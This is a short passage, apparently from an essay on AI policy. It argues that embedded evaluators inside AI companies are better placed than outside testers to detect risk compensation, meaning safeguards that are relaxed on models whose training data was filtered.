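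Someone outside the company would have to check whether it relaxed other safeguards on a filtered model. Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Embedded evaluators are better placed than outside testers to detect risk compensation, because a tester can measure how often a classifier fails but can't tell why the company stopped improving it. An evaluator who sits in on the release decision can ask whether the safeguards would have been the same if the model had learned virology.
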